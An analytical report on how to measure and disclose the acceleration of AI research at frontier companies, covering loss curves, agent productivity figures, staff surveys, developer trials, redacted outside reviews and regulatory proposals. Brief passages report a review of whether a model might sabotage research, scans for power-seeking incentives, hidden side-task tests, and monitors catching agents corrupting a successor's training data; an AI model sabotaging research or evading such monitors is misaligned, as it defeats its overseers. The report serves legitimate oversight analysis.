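If an agent-workday measures how long agents run, the first figure, 3.1 agents per person, counts effort as headcount does and doesn't show that the workforce has effectively grown fourfold. An agent that spends a day on a mistaken approach adds as much to the total as one that solves the problem. Researchers can also start more agents than they have time to supervise, and the extra agents raise the ratio even if nobody uses their work.

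Spending is a similarly weak measure of productivity. At $23,000 a day, a researcher would use nearly $6 million of computing in a year of 250 working days. If that researcher cost a hypothetical $1 million a year to employ, the agents would cost almost six times as much as the person. OpenAI presumably expects something valuable in return, but that doesn't make the researcher six times as productive. The $23,000 figure is also a maximum, and the chips could have run experiments or served customers instead.

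The success rate comes closest to measuring useful work, but calculating a speedup from it requires several other numbers. Suppose a task takes a researcher three hours, while handing it to an agent and checking the result takes half an hour. If the agent fails, the researcher has to do the whole task. With a success rate of 23%, the researcher spends an average of 2.81 hours (0.5 + 0.77 × 3), a speedup of 1.07 times. At 46%, the average falls to 2.12 hours, a speedup of 1.42 times. If such tasks fill 30% of the working week and nothing else changes, the 46% success rate speeds up the week's work about 1.1 times.

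Checking can easily cancel that gain. If giving instructions and checking took 75 minutes, the average time at a 46% success rate would be 2.87 hours, barely less than the three hours the task takes by hand. The example understates the value of agents in other respects, because a failed attempt may still contain useful code, and a researcher can try ideas that would not otherwise have been worth three hours. But it explains why agents might suddenly become useful after months of disappointing results. In the half-hour case, doubling the success rate increased the time saved more than fourfold, from 0.19 hours to 0.88.

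Success also varies greatly with the kind of work. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that agents failed 75% of complex coding tasks on inference software, which runs finished models. By Amdahl's law, the work that agents can't speed up limits how much research speeds up overall. A set of tasks also can't represent the choice of which project to attempt, and OpenAI says its people still make that choice.

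In September, OpenAI included tasks of a few days in its definition of a research intern, but in November its agents failed more than half of tasks that take an afternoon. Both statements can be true, because the intern works under human direction and the later test allowed no help. But saying that the intern "can carry out" such tasks doesn't specify how often it succeeds, and readers of the September announcement could easily have expected a more reliable system.

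More experiments don't necessarily mean more discoveries either. If researchers run twice as many experiments on the same chips, each experiment gets half the computing power on average, and the easiest ones to add may matter least. OpenAI acknowledged in September that overall progress would probably grow more slowly than its measures of activity, because research has many possible bottlenecks.

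OpenAI also included its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index among the outputs in November. It is the only one of OpenAI's measures that tracks model progress directly but, like any such index, it can't show how much the agents contributed.

### What OpenAI still withheld

The most important omission from the loss chart is training compute. Raschka praised OpenAI for unusual transparency but wanted to see the same losses plotted against compute.

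The published losses alone can't rule out that OpenAI simply trained a much larger model. OpenAI researchers found in 2020 that loss fell by about 3.4% each time training compute doubled. At that rate, reducing loss from 0.91 to 0.76 without improving methods would take about 37 times as much compute. Training compute for frontier models is commonly estimated to grow 4.5-fold a year, which would produce that increase in under two and a half years. This calculation is very rough because the 2020 finding came from web text and much smaller models.

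Mowshowitz quotes a METR employee, writing in a personal capacity, who believes that more efficient use of compute is a very large component of AI R&D acceleration. The chart doesn't show whether this is true at OpenAI, and it might even hide efficiency gains. If GPT-5.5 matched GPT-4.5's loss with a fraction of the compute, OpenAI made real progress in the 14 months between them, but the two models' points on the chart would look the same.

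Competitors face the same gaps, because they can't run their own models on OpenAI's private code and so can't tell whether a loss of 0.76 means they are ahead or behind. The curve also doesn't show which change to the data, architecture or scale produced the fall. Competitors do learn that pretraining is still worth investing in and that OpenAI has an unreleased model with an even lower loss. This might persuade a company that had concentrated on reinforcement learning to move some staff back to pretraining. By late November, though, Brockman had already spoken publicly about Spud, and anyone could buy access to GPT-6.2 Astra.

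The figures on agents are a little more practical, since they indicate which tasks agents handle well. But a competitor could learn the same thing in a few weeks by testing its own agents on its own research tasks, and the results would fit its systems better. Kaplan's reply also suggests that the harm was small. Anthropic had just insisted on removing most of METR's best evidence to avoid helping its rivals, yet it published a loss curve only 12 days after OpenAI did.

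## Evidence that public claims of acceleration run too high

A developer can keep a research method secret and still advertise its results. Investors pay more for a company that seems to be pulling ahead, and researchers like to work where progress is fastest. AI companies also sell the tools their own staff use, so claiming that those tools make engineers faster is a form of advertising. Companies could therefore overstate acceleration in public even while keeping its causes secret.

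### Incentives to advertise speed

*Behold Mythos!*, DeepLearning.AI's article on the June 2026 launch of Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, lists the models' parameter count, architecture, training data and methods as undisclosed. Anthropic was much more willing to describe results. In *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), its November launch page, which also gives prices, the company wrote that the new models had helped its engineers complete "otherwise-infeasible software migrations". Readers can't calculate a speedup from this without knowing how many migrations failed or how long the successful ones would have taken by hand.

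Anthropic has the opposite incentive in its safety documents, because its policy treats a doubling of its pace as a threshold. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, objected that Anthropic did not declare the threshold crossed in the system card for these same models, although METR had published its twofold estimate only days earlier. Even the warning in Anthropic's share prospectus that the company might soon cross the threshold is weak evidence, because investors can sue over risks left out of a prospectus, so companies often warn of events that never happen.

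Companies are therefore more likely to overstate acceleration when they address customers, and to understate it when a high figure would require them to act.

### Staff surveys at Anthropic

Anthropic has repeatedly asked its staff how much more productive its models make them.

| Model or date | Respondents | Reported productivity, compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | Fewer than 20 | Median 2, mean above 3 |
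| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 16 | Median 2, mean 2.5 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, March 2026 | 130 | Median about 4 |
| October 2026 | Informal polls | About 12 |

The mean fell between the first two surveys, although Opus 4.6 was the better model. In a group of 16, one person who answers eight instead of two raises the mean by almost 0.4, so the early surveys were too small to show a trend.

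The fourfold figure for Mythos Preview has a larger sample but came from a poll on Slack. Anthropic itself thought the true figure was somewhat lower, according to The Decoder. Redwood Research complained that Anthropic had published almost nothing about the question's wording or how long people spent answering it. Anthropic later gave more details in the system card for Claude Opus 4.7.

Redwood Research's own guess, which it made with low confidence, was that AI was as useful to Anthropic as having its staff work 1.55 times as fast at everything. It also believed that well-informed employees who had thought about the question would give an answer closer to 1.5 than to 4. Redwood Research estimates the effect on model progress with its own version of the Cobb-Douglas formula:

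model progress = ⅔ × labour^0.55 × compute^0.45 + ⅓

Labour and experiment compute are expressed as multiples of what the company would have without AI. The final third of progress comes from larger training runs. With compute unchanged, a true fourfold gain in labour makes models improve about 1.75 times as fast, while a 1.55-fold gain makes them improve 1.18 times as fast. AI was therefore already transforming Anthropic's research in the spring of 2026 if the higher figure is right, but was merely helpful if the lower one is.

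Employees may honestly report a fourfold gain because they are estimating how long their work would have taken without AI, which can overstate how much more productive they are. Suppose a researcher spends 30 hours of a 40-hour week on important work that would have taken 40 hours without AI, and the other ten building charts and dashboards that would have taken 80. She reports a threefold speedup because all this work would have taken her 120 hours. But without AI she would have skipped the charts and dashboards and spent her 40 hours on the important work. If the charts and dashboards are worth a fifth as much as that work, AI has made her only 1.2 times as productive.

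METR (2026) tried to separate speed from value in a survey of 349 technical workers. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but the median estimates of how much AI multiplied the value of their work were between 1.4 and 2, depending on the question's wording. METR's own staff, who knew its earlier research on overestimates, gave the lowest answers of any group. The sample was far from random, since only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied.

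METR also examined the seven respondents who had claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. Two had published work that METR could inspect, and METR was confident that both had exaggerated. One person's agents did seem to produce an impressive amount, though METR thought this was better described as more output than as more valuable output.

That is a reason to doubt the October polls at Anthropic, but not to dismiss them. Anthropic's staff had better models by then, and Cotra independently estimated a tenfold gain from METR's headline figure. But if the polls' factor of 12 is right, Redwood Research's formula implies that AI alone made models improve 2.9 times as fast. METR's central estimate was that all causes together made them improve about twice as fast. Either the staff overestimated their gains, or the rest of the research process holds progress back more than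 the formula assumes.

### METR's trials with software developers

In a randomised trial between February and June 2025, METR compared developers' impressions of how much AI speeds up their work with measured working times. Sixteen experienced open-source developers listed tasks in projects they knew well, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI on each one. The developers expected AI to cut the time they needed by 24%, and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval of 2% to 39%.

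The slowdown is out of date, because it was measured with the tools of early 2025. Developers may still misjudge how much AI speeds them up, but there is more than one way to correct for that. The developers thought tasks took 80% as long with AI as without it, when they really took 119% as long, about 1.5 times what they believed. If Anthropic's staff misjudged by the same ratio, a reported fourfold speedup would really be about 2.7-fold. If they instead misjudged by the same 39 percentage points, tasks that seemed to take 25% as long would really take 64% as long, a speedup of about 1.6-fold.

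The lower figure is close to Redwood Research's guess, but subtracting a fixed number of points would limit the corrected speedup to 2.6, even for a researcher who reported that AI did everything instantly. A fixed correction becomes less believable as the tools improve, and a trial with 16 people can't show which correction is right.

METR (2026) began a follow-up in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who submitted more than 800 tasks.

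| Group | Change in time when AI was allowed | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original trial, early 2025 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Returning developers | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| New developers | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

Both new intervals include zero effect from AI. METR nevertheless thinks the results probably understate the benefit, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part for this reason, though METR's cut in pay from $150 an hour to $50 may also have contributed. Between 30% and 50% of developers said they had held back some tasks because they might have had to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that would take him 20 hours but that AI could finish in two.

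Leaving a few tasks out of a trial can hide a large gain. Suppose a developer has nine tasks that take two hours each by hand and 1.8 hours with AI, and a tenth that takes 20 hours by hand and two with AI. If he submits only the nine, the trial measures a speedup of 1.11. If he submitted all ten, it would measure 2.09. The higher figure is a fair measure of his productivity only if he would have spent 20 hours on the tenth task without AI. If he would have abandoned it, counting all 18 hours as saved overstates the gain.

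The reanalysis *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* tried to allow for the missing tasks and developers. Even with assumptions chosen to favour a large effect, it estimated a speedup of only 20%. But no reanalysis can recover what people would have done on tasks they never submitted. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that recent models cause "material acceleration" and that this kind of trial has become unreliable.

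The trials are therefore still evidence that people misjudge how much AI helps them, but no longer evidence that AI doesn't help. They also don't measure research at frontier companies, where staff use stronger models on different work.

### Counting code and agents

Activity records don't depend on people's impressions, which can be wrong, but they can include work that nobody needed. Kwa estimates that coding agents make individual researchers about 2.5 times as productive, based on the eightfold rise in the code that Anthropic's engineers merge. Kwa also lists several reasons the estimate could be too high.

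AI may use more lines of code to do the same job. In METR's 2025 trial, developers who had some tasks with AI allowed and some without wrote an estimated 1.83 times as many lines when they could use it (range 1.22 to 2.57). If the same is true at Anthropic, the eightfold rise is really 4.4-fold, and Kwa's model gives a productivity gain of 1.84 to 2.08. Researchers may also write code because it has become easy or enjoyable, even if it adds little to their research.

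Kwa's best argument against a large correction is the timing of the increase. Code per person was 2.5 times the old level in late 2025, when AI already wrote most of it, then rose to 5.8 times and eight times the old level in the next two quarters. Wordier code can explain much of the early rise, but it can explain the later rise only if the models began writing much wordier code in those months, and Kwa's impression is that they did not.

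Agent hours are a less direct measure of useful output. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that by August, interactive agents worked six times as many hours as employees. OpenAI's comparable figure of 3.1 agent-workdays per human workday has the same weakness. Even Anthropic's non-technical staff would need half their working week to read everything their agents wrote, so some of it probably goes unread.

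Wilmers and colleagues also provide evidence that the gains are real. They followed the same employees over time and found that output rose as people adopted new AI tools, which rules out hiring more productive people at Anthropic as the explanation. But other changes at the same time could also have raised output. For example, growing demand for Claude could have caused the rise in sales per representative without any help from AI.

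AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) summarises an October study, reported by Ars Technica, in which coding agents led to more code but not more finished software, because people had to review all the code.

### How secrecy inflates a claim

Anthropic divides its code by the number of people who contributed any in the previous 12 months, so the average can change when the mix of contributors does. Suppose a company has 100 full-time programmers who each write ten units of code and 100 occasional contributors who each write one. The average is 5.5. If the occasional contributors stop, it rises to ten, an apparent speedup of 1.8 times, although nobody works faster. Kwa thinks this is unlikely to have happened at Anthropic. If salespeople had started to write a little code, the average would instead understate any speedup. Outsiders can't rule out either possibility without the list of contributors.

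Hidden failures can inflate a claim much more. Suppose staff give an AI model 20 tasks that would each take ten hours by hand. The model finishes five in an hour each. On each of the other 15, staff lose two hours before they give up and do the work themselves. The 20 tasks take 185 hours instead of 200, a speedup of 8%. The company can truthfully announce that its model completed five research tasks ten times as fast as a person, and only somebody with the full log could discover the overall speedup.

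Even that log omits the tasks that a company never gives to AI. If the 20 tasks make up half of the staff's work and the other half continues at its old speed, the overall gain falls to about 4%.

Open research can contain the same errors, but other people can rerun the experiments or count what the authors left out. A developer that keeps its logs private for commercial reasons prevents these checks, whether or not it means to mislead anyone.

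### Forecasts of AI progress

Most forecasters predicted less AI progress than occurred. If companies' public claims had greatly exaggerated progress, people who believed them should have predicted far too much. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with what followed. Superforecasters, who have exceptional records at predicting world events, and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but also expected too little.

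Todd's own forecasts were bolder than most but still too low. He predicted that AI would solve 32% of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. Models reached 40% a year early and 94% by September 2026. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median respondent expected AI to solve a famous open problem in mathematics in about 2054. OpenAI announced a solution to one, the Navier–Stokes problem, 21 months after the survey.

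Company leaders were the main group to err in the other direction, expecting progress too soon, though Todd thinks they were only slightly off. Events they expected within six months generally took between six and 18. That may be a small error in years, but 18 months is three times as long as they expected.

AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) gives a harsher assessment. It tracks prominent predictions, and only one of the five it had settled by August had come true. The failures included Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's forecast that AI would write 90% of code by 2025 and Sam Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce that year. Five predictions chosen for their prominence are a poor sample, and a strict deadline counts a near miss as a complete failure. By mid-2026, Anthropic's leaders estimated that Claude wrote more than 90% of the company's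 own code, including scripts and experiments. Amodei's forecast thus came true at his own company about half a year late, which fits Todd's rule, but he had not limited it to one company.

The best-known scenario of rapid AI progress, *AI 2027*, also predicted faster progress than occurred. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress was moving at about 65% of the predicted pace. Lifland and Kokotajlo, who had helped write *AI 2027*, later raised this estimate to about 75%.

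Todd's results are good evidence against the idea that AI progress in general was mostly hype, but much weaker evidence about claims of faster research. A forecaster can underestimate next year's benchmark scores while a company overestimates how much AI helps its staff, particularly if it is also spending far more on compute. Company leaders may have done well because they knew about unreleased models, but a habitual optimist would also have looked well informed when progress was unusually fast.

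Forecasters also made mistakes that had nothing to do with secrecy. In early 2025 Todd didn't know whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often chose a figure between the old trend and the new one. He also misread how benchmark scores rise. If a model's score has doubled from 2% to 4%, a similar step from 10% would take it to 20%, not 12%. Todd corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025, and his forecasts improved without access to companies' secrets.

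### The direction of each error

The likely direction of error depends on how each kind of public evidence comes about.

| Public evidence | Likely error | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Staff impressions | Too high | Staff count time saved on work they would otherwise have skipped |
| Counts of code or agent hours | Too high | The counts include work that adds little |
| Launch announcements | Too high | Companies choose their successes |
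| Trials in which people must give up AI | Too low | The keenest users and most suitable tasks drop out |
| Released models | Too low after a recent speedup | The newest models are still internal |
| Published methods | Too low | Companies withhold the most valuable ones |

These are tendencies with exceptions. Released models can make progress look too fast, for instance, when a company shortens the delay before release.

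Two pieces of evidence that err in opposite directions can help bracket Anthropic's true acceleration. Scores available before METR's assessment suggested about 1.7, and the October staff polls imply 2.9 under Redwood Research's formula. METR's estimate of about two lies between them. But the upper figure depends heavily on how much labour matters compared with chips. Redwood Research considers labour exponents from 0.3 to 0.7 somewhat plausible, and across that range the polls' twelvefold answer implies an acceleration anywhere from 1.7 to 4.1.

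## Ways to report acceleration without revealing methods

A developer can let outsiders judge its pace without publishing its training recipe. It can show the evidence to a reviewer who publishes only conclusions, or release a few figures on how fast its models improve without explaining why. Governments can also compel disclosure, and employees sometimes disclose information themselves. In each case, it is hard to inform the public without telling competitors nearly as much.

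### Outside review with redactions

In October 2026 Anthropic said it was giving evaluators deep access because it could not publish everything relevant to safety. It said malicious actors could use some of the information, and other parts, such as compute and training information, were commercially sensitive. Evaluators could instead share evidence and reasoned conclusions. Anthropic had also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

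How much the public learns from such a review depends on its terms, which changed considerably during 2026. In March, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* examined whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage research or security. In May, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. In October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) followed terms agreed before Anthropic widened METR's access. The assessment of acceleration came in November.

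| Review | What the company could do | What METR told readers about redactions |
|---|---|---|
| March, sabotage | Redact sensitive information or veto the whole review | What kind of change Anthropic had required |
| May, four companies | Withdraw silently, or redact and anonymise its own information | Only redactions that METR considered highly relevant to its conclusions |
| October, misalignment | Redact any part or veto the whole review | That Anthropic had redacted nothing |
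| November, acceleration | Redact any non-public information | That Anthropic had redacted most of the key evidence, and which conclusions depended on it |

The veto in March was less dangerous than it looks, because Anthropic let METR say publicly that a review was under way, and readers would have noticed if the review never appeared. The silent exit in May was worse in this respect, because nobody outside would know if a fifth company had joined and then left over embarrassing results. People can draw conclusions from a company's silence only if they know it is withholding something, which the redaction notice in November at least disclosed.

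The companies in the May review gave METR access to their most capable internal models, with full reasoning traces, and information about trends in their pace of progress. They could not veto the public report, which METR sent them a week early as a courtesy. The report appeared about nine weeks after the period it covered, so staff might already have replaced the models it described.

Competitors might learn much more from a reviewer than from a review's published conclusions, which reveal little. METR has worked with the competitors OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, and its staff could pass a secret from one to another in a careless conversation. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality. At the most restricted level, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename.

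These precautions make the reviewers' work harder. Cotra (2026), in *Total research transparency would be nice*, recalls that for months only a tiny group within METR could see and discuss all the information behind the May report. When METR could talk to more of its peers, those peers raised a series of new considerations.

Cotra also found it hard to ask open-ended questions. Each question had to be obviously connected to the risk of misalignment, in which a model pursues goals its developers did not intend. METR could ask whether companies used architectures that let models think in something other than human language, and all four said they did not. It could not ask a company to describe its training process in detail. A reviewer with this restriction can test explanations of an acceleration that it already suspects, but is unlikely to discover one it hasn't thought of. METR's longer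 stay at Anthropic in the autumn, with interviews and internal data, was better suited to finding unexpected explanations.

### METR's verdict on five redactions

For the March review, METR read Anthropic's full sabotage report, including five passages that Anthropic planned to remove from the public version. METR judged these redactions by four criteria:

- **Scope:** what kind of material Anthropic removed, and how much.
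- **Justification:** whether METR agreed with Anthropic's public reasons.
- **Balance:** whether the redactions weighed Anthropic's legitimate interests fairly against society's interest in transparency.
- **Materiality:** whether the missing passages mattered to any of METR's substantive disagreements with the report.

Anthropic said that four of the redactions protected intellectual property and the fifth protected public safety. METR broadly agreed, although one of the four passages was commercially sensitive but contained no intellectual property, and METR thought the reason given for the fifth should also mention operational security. METR judged that publishing any of the five passages would have harmed Anthropic without significantly improving the public's understanding of the risk. Anthropic could have published part of one passage with little harm to itself. The redacted material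 had little influence on METR's conclusions.

Redaction can therefore be nearly harmless, at least when the subject is sabotage. A case about sabotage rests largely on tests of a model's behavior, and a company can describe the results without helping rivals build anything. A case about acceleration rests on training compute, algorithmic progress and forecasts, which are much closer to what rivals want. By the same criteria, the November redactions would score far worse on materiality.

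In the March review, METR asked Anthropic about more than two dozen points. Anthropic left many of its answers out of the sabotage report, and METR did not assess whether it should have included them. A company can therefore avoid having a redaction judged by omitting the material from the document to begin with, and readers will see no sign that anything is missing.

METR, an outside reviewer, published some of what Anthropic had told it privately. Anthropic had scanned its reinforcement learning environments for incentives to seek power, and the scan had failed on 4% of them. Anthropic also admitted that one test of the model's ability to carry out hidden side tasks had methodological problems.

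METR also caught a misleading summary of a result that was already public. Anthropic's report relied on a survey in which none of 16 employees believed that better software around Opus 4.6 could make it a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. The summary left out that five of them had first answered differently. According to the model's system card, three had originally considered this likely and two had thought it already possible, but all five changed their answers after Anthropic followed up with them. METR worried that the follow-up had pressured them.

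Anthropic revised the sabotage report after METR's first comments, and METR dropped two significant objections and six minor ones. METR published its reviews of both versions, so readers can see what changed. Anthropic's only redaction of the review itself led METR to reword a minor point to reveal less about how scale and training had changed between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. The redaction was sensible in a document about sabotage, but an outsider would need that kind of detail to explain an acceleration.

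### Dependence on continued access

Under Anthropic's own standard, evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate and should not depend on it financially or operationally. METR easily meets the first part. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, report that it relies on donations. But AI companies also give it free tokens and access to their models. Even if METR bought its own tokens, it would still depend on the companies for access to unreleased models and the people who trained them.

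METR acknowledges that its need for good relationships with the companies influenced its decision to offer a silent exit in May and its reluctance to contest redactions. One reader commented that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation. METR also sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. It stands by its conclusions, and each of these choices is reasonable by itself, but they all favour the companies.

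That is broadly true of a voluntary arrangement, but companies that have promised outside review also need someone credible to carry it out. Having several evaluators wouldn't necessarily make those reviews tougher, since a company could choose the friendliest.

*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that evaluators should publish as much as possible of the evidence behind their conclusions, so that other scientists can tell which evaluators are competent. Readers would still have to trust that an evaluator wasn't lying, but they could form their own view of the hard questions. Cotra's example is METR's investigation of a hacking incident involving OpenAI's agents and the company Hugging Face, for which METR published an appendix on its methods but not its prompts or code.

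Heavy redaction defeats this remedy because it removes the material readers would use to check the evaluator. A contract could also reduce the pressure by guaranteeing the evaluator access for a fixed period, whatever it finds. According to Brinsa, METR did keep sole control of its methods and conclusions in the autumn.

Cotra also argues that public documents help spread good safety practices, which complicates the case for secrecy. Competitors find it legally and socially difficult to share detailed information in private, so they learn about one another's safety work mainly from these documents. A company can then copy a better way of monitoring its models. A method that speeds up research would spread the same way, so an evaluator has to separate such methods from safety information, though some methods belong to both categories.

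### Figures that show pace but not method

A developer could publish its models' scores on a capabilities index, with the date most staff could first use each model. METR's chart of Anthropic's scores shows that this is practical. Competitors would learn that a stronger model exists, when it arrived and roughly how good it is, but not whether it came from better data, a new algorithm or more chips. To hide even its current level, a developer could publish only the ratio of its recent pace of improvement to its earlier pace.

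Vaguer dates would protect the developer further, but they quickly make the measurement unreliable. Suppose a company's pace has doubled, and outsiders measure the latest year's gain between two models that staff received about 12 months apart. If the company rounds each date to the nearest month, the interval could appear to be 11 to 13 months, and the measured acceleration would be between about 1.8 and 2.2. If it rounds to the nearest quarter, the interval could appear as short as nine months or as long as 15, and the result could range from 1.6 to 2.7. Monthly dates give outsiders a usable estimate while giving rivals little extra help.

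The choice of index leaves more room for manipulation. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that progress on its index accelerated by 90% in April 2024, while METR's measure of how long a task models can complete accelerated by 40% that October. Epoch AI regards the two results as consistent because both show a speedup in the same year. But a company that could choose its measure after seeing the results could report a speedup of either 1.9 or 1.4 times. To prevent this, the company would have to commit to an index in advance, and an outside reviewer would have to check the scores. The reviewer should also ask whether a small team had access to a better model than most staff did.

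In autumn 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed other public measures: how much of the company's AI research AI performs, how well people oversee its agents, and how it allocates its compute. The paper gives a snapshot of each. Only the first bears directly on whether AI is causing the acceleration, and none measures the acceleration itself. A rival could learn from them which parts of the work agents now handle, but not how to make its own agents do that work.

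Publishing how compute is divided also doesn't show how fast the total is growing, but a company could report that growth as a range. Suppose a new model is known to perform as if it had 12 times the effective compute of the last one, and the company says only that physical compute grew three to six times. Outsiders can then infer that better methods account for a factor of two to four. Competitors can probably already estimate such a broad range from chip purchases, and an auditor could confirm it without publishing the exact figure.

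### Common limits on perplexity

Pachocki wants developers to use their loss figures to decide when to slow down. In Kaplan's summary of the proposal, each company could adopt "common limits" based on loss and other measurements, and commit not to cross a limit until it had reached a particular milestone in its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour.

Reporting against an agreed loss limit would require less disclosure than the curves that OpenAI and Anthropic have published. A company would just need to show an auditor that its best model's loss was still above the limit. The public would learn only whether the company had passed the limit, and a rival could infer almost nothing about its methods from that.

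However, companies would need a common test text, and OpenAI's figures come from its private code. An independent body could keep a text secret and run each company's model on it inside that company's own servers. Dividing the total error by the number of characters instead of tokens would correct for companies splitting text differently. The text would still favour some models. If it were mostly code, a company that trained heavily on code would reach the limit sooner than an equally capable one that didn't.

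Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, considers loss an excellent research tool but says a complete system of limits would have to make up for its drawbacks. The most obvious drawback is that loss leaves out gains from reinforcement learning. If closed models resembled the downloadable ones that Ivanov studied, a developer that stopped at a limit could keep improving its models at about half the usual pace. "Other measurements" would therefore have to include some test of finished models.

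Companies might also reach the limits often. OpenAI's log-perplexity has recently fallen by about 0.156 a year, so the company would reach limits set 0.05 apart roughly every four months. Each time, somebody would have to decide whether monitoring was good enough to continue, and nobody can measure the quality of monitoring as precisely as loss. If each company judges its own milestones, it could pass itself even when its monitoring is inadequate.

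### What the law requires

Three sets of rules require developers to tell a government something about how they use models internally.

| Rules | What the authorities receive | What the public can read | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Summaries of assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use | The company's risk framework, with redactions | In force since January 2026 |
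| New York's RAISE Act | Similar information, and faster reports of incidents | The company's risk framework, with redactions | Due to take effect on 1 January 2027 |
| EU code of practice | A report on each model, including its use in developing other models | At most a summary, without sensitive commercial information | Voluntary, though the Commission has been able to enforce the law behind it since August 2026 |

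SB 53's main duties apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations. These companies must publish a framework that explains, among other things, how they manage catastrophic risk from the internal use of their models. They must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of that risk, every three months by default or on another reasonable schedule they set.

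SB 53 defines catastrophic risk narrowly, as one involving more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A company doesn't have to report that its research has doubled in speed unless the speedup affects its assessment of such a risk. A careful state official might infer an acceleration from several quarterly summaries, but the law doesn't prescribe a measure of it.

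California lets companies redact the documents they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. A company must describe the nature of each redaction and the reason for it, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years. Readers therefore learn roughly as much about a redaction as METR could tell them in November, except that the company writes the description and no reviewer says whether the missing material matters.

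The summaries on internal use are exempt from California's public records law, which keeps them from competitors but also from academics and independent forecasters. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. An OpenAI researcher who used coding agents at the highest daily rate the company has reported would use $1 million worth of computing in about 44 days.

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and later amendments brought it close to California's SB 53. Companies will have 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days under SB 53. Both laws face political uncertainty because President Trump ordered the Justice Department that same month to challenge state AI laws that conflict with federal policy, though an executive order can't repeal a state law by itself.

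European rules deal more directly with AI that speeds up AI research. The code of practice, a voluntary way to comply with the EU's AI Act, treats the ability to automate AI research as a possible source of risk. Its signatories include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. They give the EU's AI Office a report that describes in general terms how they trained a model and how they have used it or expect to use it, including to develop other models. But the report is due when a company puts a model on the European market. A model that stays inside an American company may never require one, even though outsiders know least about such models.

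Congress could go further and issue a subpoena, as Mowshowitz and others have urged for METR's unredacted assessment. Trade secrecy doesn't give a company a general right to refuse a congressional committee. The committee could study the material in private, but it could also publish or leak it, and then competitors would have all of it.

A subpoena aimed only at this document would also punish Anthropic for giving METR access. A company that had never commissioned an assessment would have nothing comparable to hand over, so its lawyers would see a reason not to commission one. Congress could avoid this by demanding the same basic data from every large developer, such as dated index scores for internal models and the growth of training compute.

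### Waiting periods and release before use

Amodei has suggested a law that would make companies wait before using a newly trained model to help develop a more capable one. As Patel describes it, the wait might be 60 to 90 days at first and much longer later. Patel supports this but would also require the company to release the model to the public, and keep it available for at least 90 days, before using it to build a successor.

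Suppose a company finishes training a model on 1 January and needs 60 days to make it safe for customers. The table shows when its researchers could start using the model under each rule, with a 90-day period for both.

| | Amodei's waiting period | Patel's rule |
|---|---|---|
| The company releases the model on 2 March | 1 April | 31 May |
| The company releases the model on 1 June | 1 April | 30 August |
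| The company never releases the model | 1 April | Never |

Amodei's rule would slow the use of AI in research, but the public might learn nothing about the model. Under Patel's rule, outsiders could test every model for three months before it helped to build another. Each month a company delayed releasing the model would also delay its own research by a month, so it would no longer gain an advantage by keeping the model internal. The company would not have to publish any part of its training recipe.

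Competitors would benefit because they could use the model and try to distil it. Patel accepts that the public version might have to refuse to do advanced AI research, so that foreign rivals can't use it to speed up their own work while American companies wait. That restriction would prevent outsiders from testing the ability that matters most for measuring acceleration. The company could give selected evaluators a version without this restriction, as OpenAI did when METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol.

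Patel argues that any problem a developer has to solve before releasing a model is one it also has to solve before trusting a model to build its successor. If the developer's monitors can't catch a model helping someone make a weapon, they can't be relied on to catch a group of agents corrupting the next model's training data. This argument is persuasive about monitoring, but less so about deliberate misuse by customers.

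Both rules would be hard to enforce. Developers update their models continually, and a regulator would have to decide when an update counts as a new model. If a 3% improvement didn't count, a developer could make ten in a row and have a model about 34% better without waiting. Inspectors would also need access to internal logs to find out which model wrote a piece of training code. Patel intends the rule for the whole industry, but a developer in a country without it could still use its newest model immediately.

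### Total research transparency

The most radical proposal is to stop protecting research methods. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, published *Plan A*, its recommendations for how the United States should handle AI that surpasses human abilities. The plan centres on an arms control agreement under which the United States and China would jointly regulate frontier development. To make the agreement work, the plan would let everyone see almost everything an AI researcher can see, including training code, architectures and scaling curves, and run any experiment a researcher can run. Model weights and customer data would remain protected, and even the researchers could not see the weights.

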